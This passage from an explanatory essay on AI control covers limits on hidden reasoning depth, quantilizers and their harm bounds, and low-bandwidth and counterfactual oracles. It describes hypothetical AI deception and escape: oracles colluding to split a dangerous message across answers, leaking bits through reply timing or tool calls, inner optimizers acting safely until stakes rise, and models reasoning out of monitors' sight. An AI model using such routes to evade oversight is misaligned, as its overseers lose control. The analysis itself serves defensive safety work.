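Because the rule is simple, it counts text as interpretable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish. A low score therefore limits how much reasoning can happen outside the text, but not how much the text can conceal. The rule also doesn't count work done by outside tools, so a model could send a planning problem to another program without changing its score.

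Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the worst things an AI system might do, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of itself, take a long chain of reasoning. If so, a model with low depth would have to do some of that reasoning in the text it writes, where a monitor might catch it. They accept that other kinds of harm don't need long reasoning.

Turning this into a certificate would require proving that harmful planning needs a depth of more than, say, 8,600, and nobody has that lower bound either. Limited depth also doesn't imply limited ability. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It said GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from 6 minutes for earlier models.

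That improvement may not require much extra depth. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pre-training and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without writing. Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of that paper, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

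To keep opaque depth low, developers also have to give up designs that reason in internal numbers, which may turn out to be more capable, and use more resources to write everything out.

### Choosing from a trusted source

Restricting how strongly a system selects its actions gives a guarantee that needs no lower bound. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced such a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned about systems that look for the highest-scoring action when the score leaves out something people care about. For example, a system that has to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its score doesn't penalize crashes.

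Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful human trader might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top-scoring 1% of that distribution.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let γ(a) be the probability that the trusted source chooses action a, and let c(a) be the harm to expect from that action, which is never negative. The expected harm from the trusted source is then

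h = Σ_a γ(a) c(a)

Take the highest-scoring actions until their probabilities under γ add up to q, splitting the last action if necessary. The quantilizer picks from this set in proportion to γ, so it chooses an action in the set with probability γ(a)/q and any other action with probability 0. (The split action gets a smaller probability.) No action has a probability above γ(a)/q, so the expected harm is at most

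Σ_a (γ(a)/q) c(a) = h/q

If the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 times.

The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so they could come from an enormous subprocess that nobody understands and that chooses them to cause as much harm as possible. In the worst case, it would give every disastrous action a top score, and the risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000. A length limit was supposed to give this kind of guarantee, but here the subprocess can be any size, as long as it affects the world only through its scores.

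No rule with the same protection can achieve a higher average score than a quantilizer. Suppose a rule keeps expected harm to at most h/q, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. It can't choose any action a with probability above γ(a)/q, because a might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as possible.

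A simpler version is to draw N actions from the trusted source and let the subprocess choose one. The harm from the chosen action can't exceed the total harm from all N, so the expected harm is at most N × h. With N = 100, this is the same bound as for q = 0.01.

### What quantilizers cost

A quantilizer can find only what the trusted source might have produced. Suppose a careful engineer solves a problem in one attempt in 1,000 and causes a disaster in one in a million. With q = 0.001 and a score that reliably ranks solutions above failures, a quantilizer solves the problem every time, and the risk of disaster is at most 1 in 1,000. If the engineer succeeds only once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion to find a solution reliably. The bound on the risk is then 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Quantilizers therefore help only with tasks where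 the trusted source is much more likely to succeed than to cause a disaster.

The bound also gets worse with repeated use. If each decision carries a separate risk, the risks add up, so a hundred decisions at 1 in 10,000 each carry a total risk of at most 1 in 100. But a disaster might require a particular combination of decisions, each harmless in itself. Three decisions with q = 0.01 can make a given combination up to 100³, or a million, times more likely, which cancels out the original million-to-one safety margin. One remedy is to draw complete plans from the trusted source and select once among them.

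The guarantee depends entirely on the trusted source, and h is hard to measure when it is small. Even if engineers observed three million decisions without a disaster, they could be only 95% confident that h was below one in a million. People are also too slow to supply most of the samples, so engineers would probably train a network to imitate them. That network might contain an inner optimizer that behaves like a careful human until the stakes are high, which would put the risk in the distribution that the proof assumes is safe.

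### Oracles that can say very little

When a subprocess picks one of 100 proposals, its entire influence on the world is a number from 1 to 100, which is less than 7 bits. Designers can also limit the number of bits directly, without a trusted source of actions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this idea to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could do so by sending people the right message.

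Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list people have prepared. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This resembles the threshold n₀ for programs, but short messages are much easier to examine. There are only 32 messages of 5 bits, and a person can consider what would happen after each one.

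If nobody can examine every message, a simple calculation still gives a bound. Let H(s) be the expected harm from sending the k-bit message s, which again is never negative, and let h be the average harm from a random message:

h = (1/2^k) Σ_s H(s)

The sum over all messages is therefore 2^k × h. No single message can do more harm than all of them together, so the worst message has an expected harm of at most

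2^k × h

If a random 5-bit message has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster, an oracle that chooses the message can raise that chance to at most 32 in a million. This bound doesn't depend on the oracle's intelligence, goals or knowledge. If the chance for a random message stays the same, each extra bit doubles the bound. At 13 bits it is just under 1%, and at 20 bits it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the risk.

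A random message is a kind of trusted source, so the bound is useful only if such a message is safe in the actual situation. If the system opens a floodgate whenever it receives a 1, a random bit opens it half the time, and the bound is useless. A message's meaning also depends on the question. For instance, if investors learn that an oracle has named a company as next week's best performer, they may push up its share price and make the prediction come true.

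### Several short answers

The guarantee weakens quickly if oracles can spread a message over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can judge the first half before seeing the second, the two oracles can each deliver half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

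In general, m answers of k bits make up one message of km bits, and the factor in the bound rises to

2^(km)

Suppose a random series of 5-bit answers has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster, however many answers it contains. The table compares this worst case with the case where each answer has only its own separate effect, so the risks add up.

| Answers | Bound if the answers can combine | Bound if their effects are separate |
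|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 in a million | 32 in a million |
| 2 | 1,024 in a million | 64 in a million |
| 3 | About 3% | 96 in a million |
| 4 | No guarantee | 128 in a million |

Erasing the oracle's memory between answers helps, but doesn't guarantee that the answers' effects are separate. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles share no memory, yet they can still collude because they have the same goal and each can predict what the other will send. The people who receive the answers can also remember earlier ones. To justify the smaller bound, engineers have to make sure that nothing carries over from one answer to the next, either in the oracle or in the people who receive its answers.

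Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each answer, rewarding the oracle for it and shutting the oracle down before asking the next question. An oracle that pursues only its next reward then has no reason to make its answer part of a longer message. This works if the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose, but an inner optimizer may pursue something else. For an untrusted subprocess, it is safer to rely on a limit on the number of bits it can output than on assumptions about its goals.

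The same weakness affects Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, which can give answers of any length. On occasional, randomly chosen runs, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it should answer as if nobody will. This removes its incentive to manipulate readers, but doesn't stop a subprocess that values manipulation for its own sake.

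Engineers also have to count every bit that gets out. If an oracle can choose when to reply and an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the timing can carry another 10 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time avoids this. Access to outside tools would defeat the limit, since each request to a tool is also an output.

Output limits are practical only at a boundary that engineers control. They don't suit a subprocess inside a transformer, because it may pass on 80,000 bits for each token, which would make the factor in the bound 2^80,000.

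Even when the boundary is controlled, an answer of a few bits can only do things like pick a medical treatment from a list or identify the better of two designs. It can't convey a proof or a computer program. People also have to think of the options themselves, which rules out many of the questions they would most want a superhuman adviser to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that some subtle questions are still possible. To find out which of 32 research projects is the most promising, a funder could support the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. But the comparison would take years, and the oracle couldn't give its next answer until it was finished.
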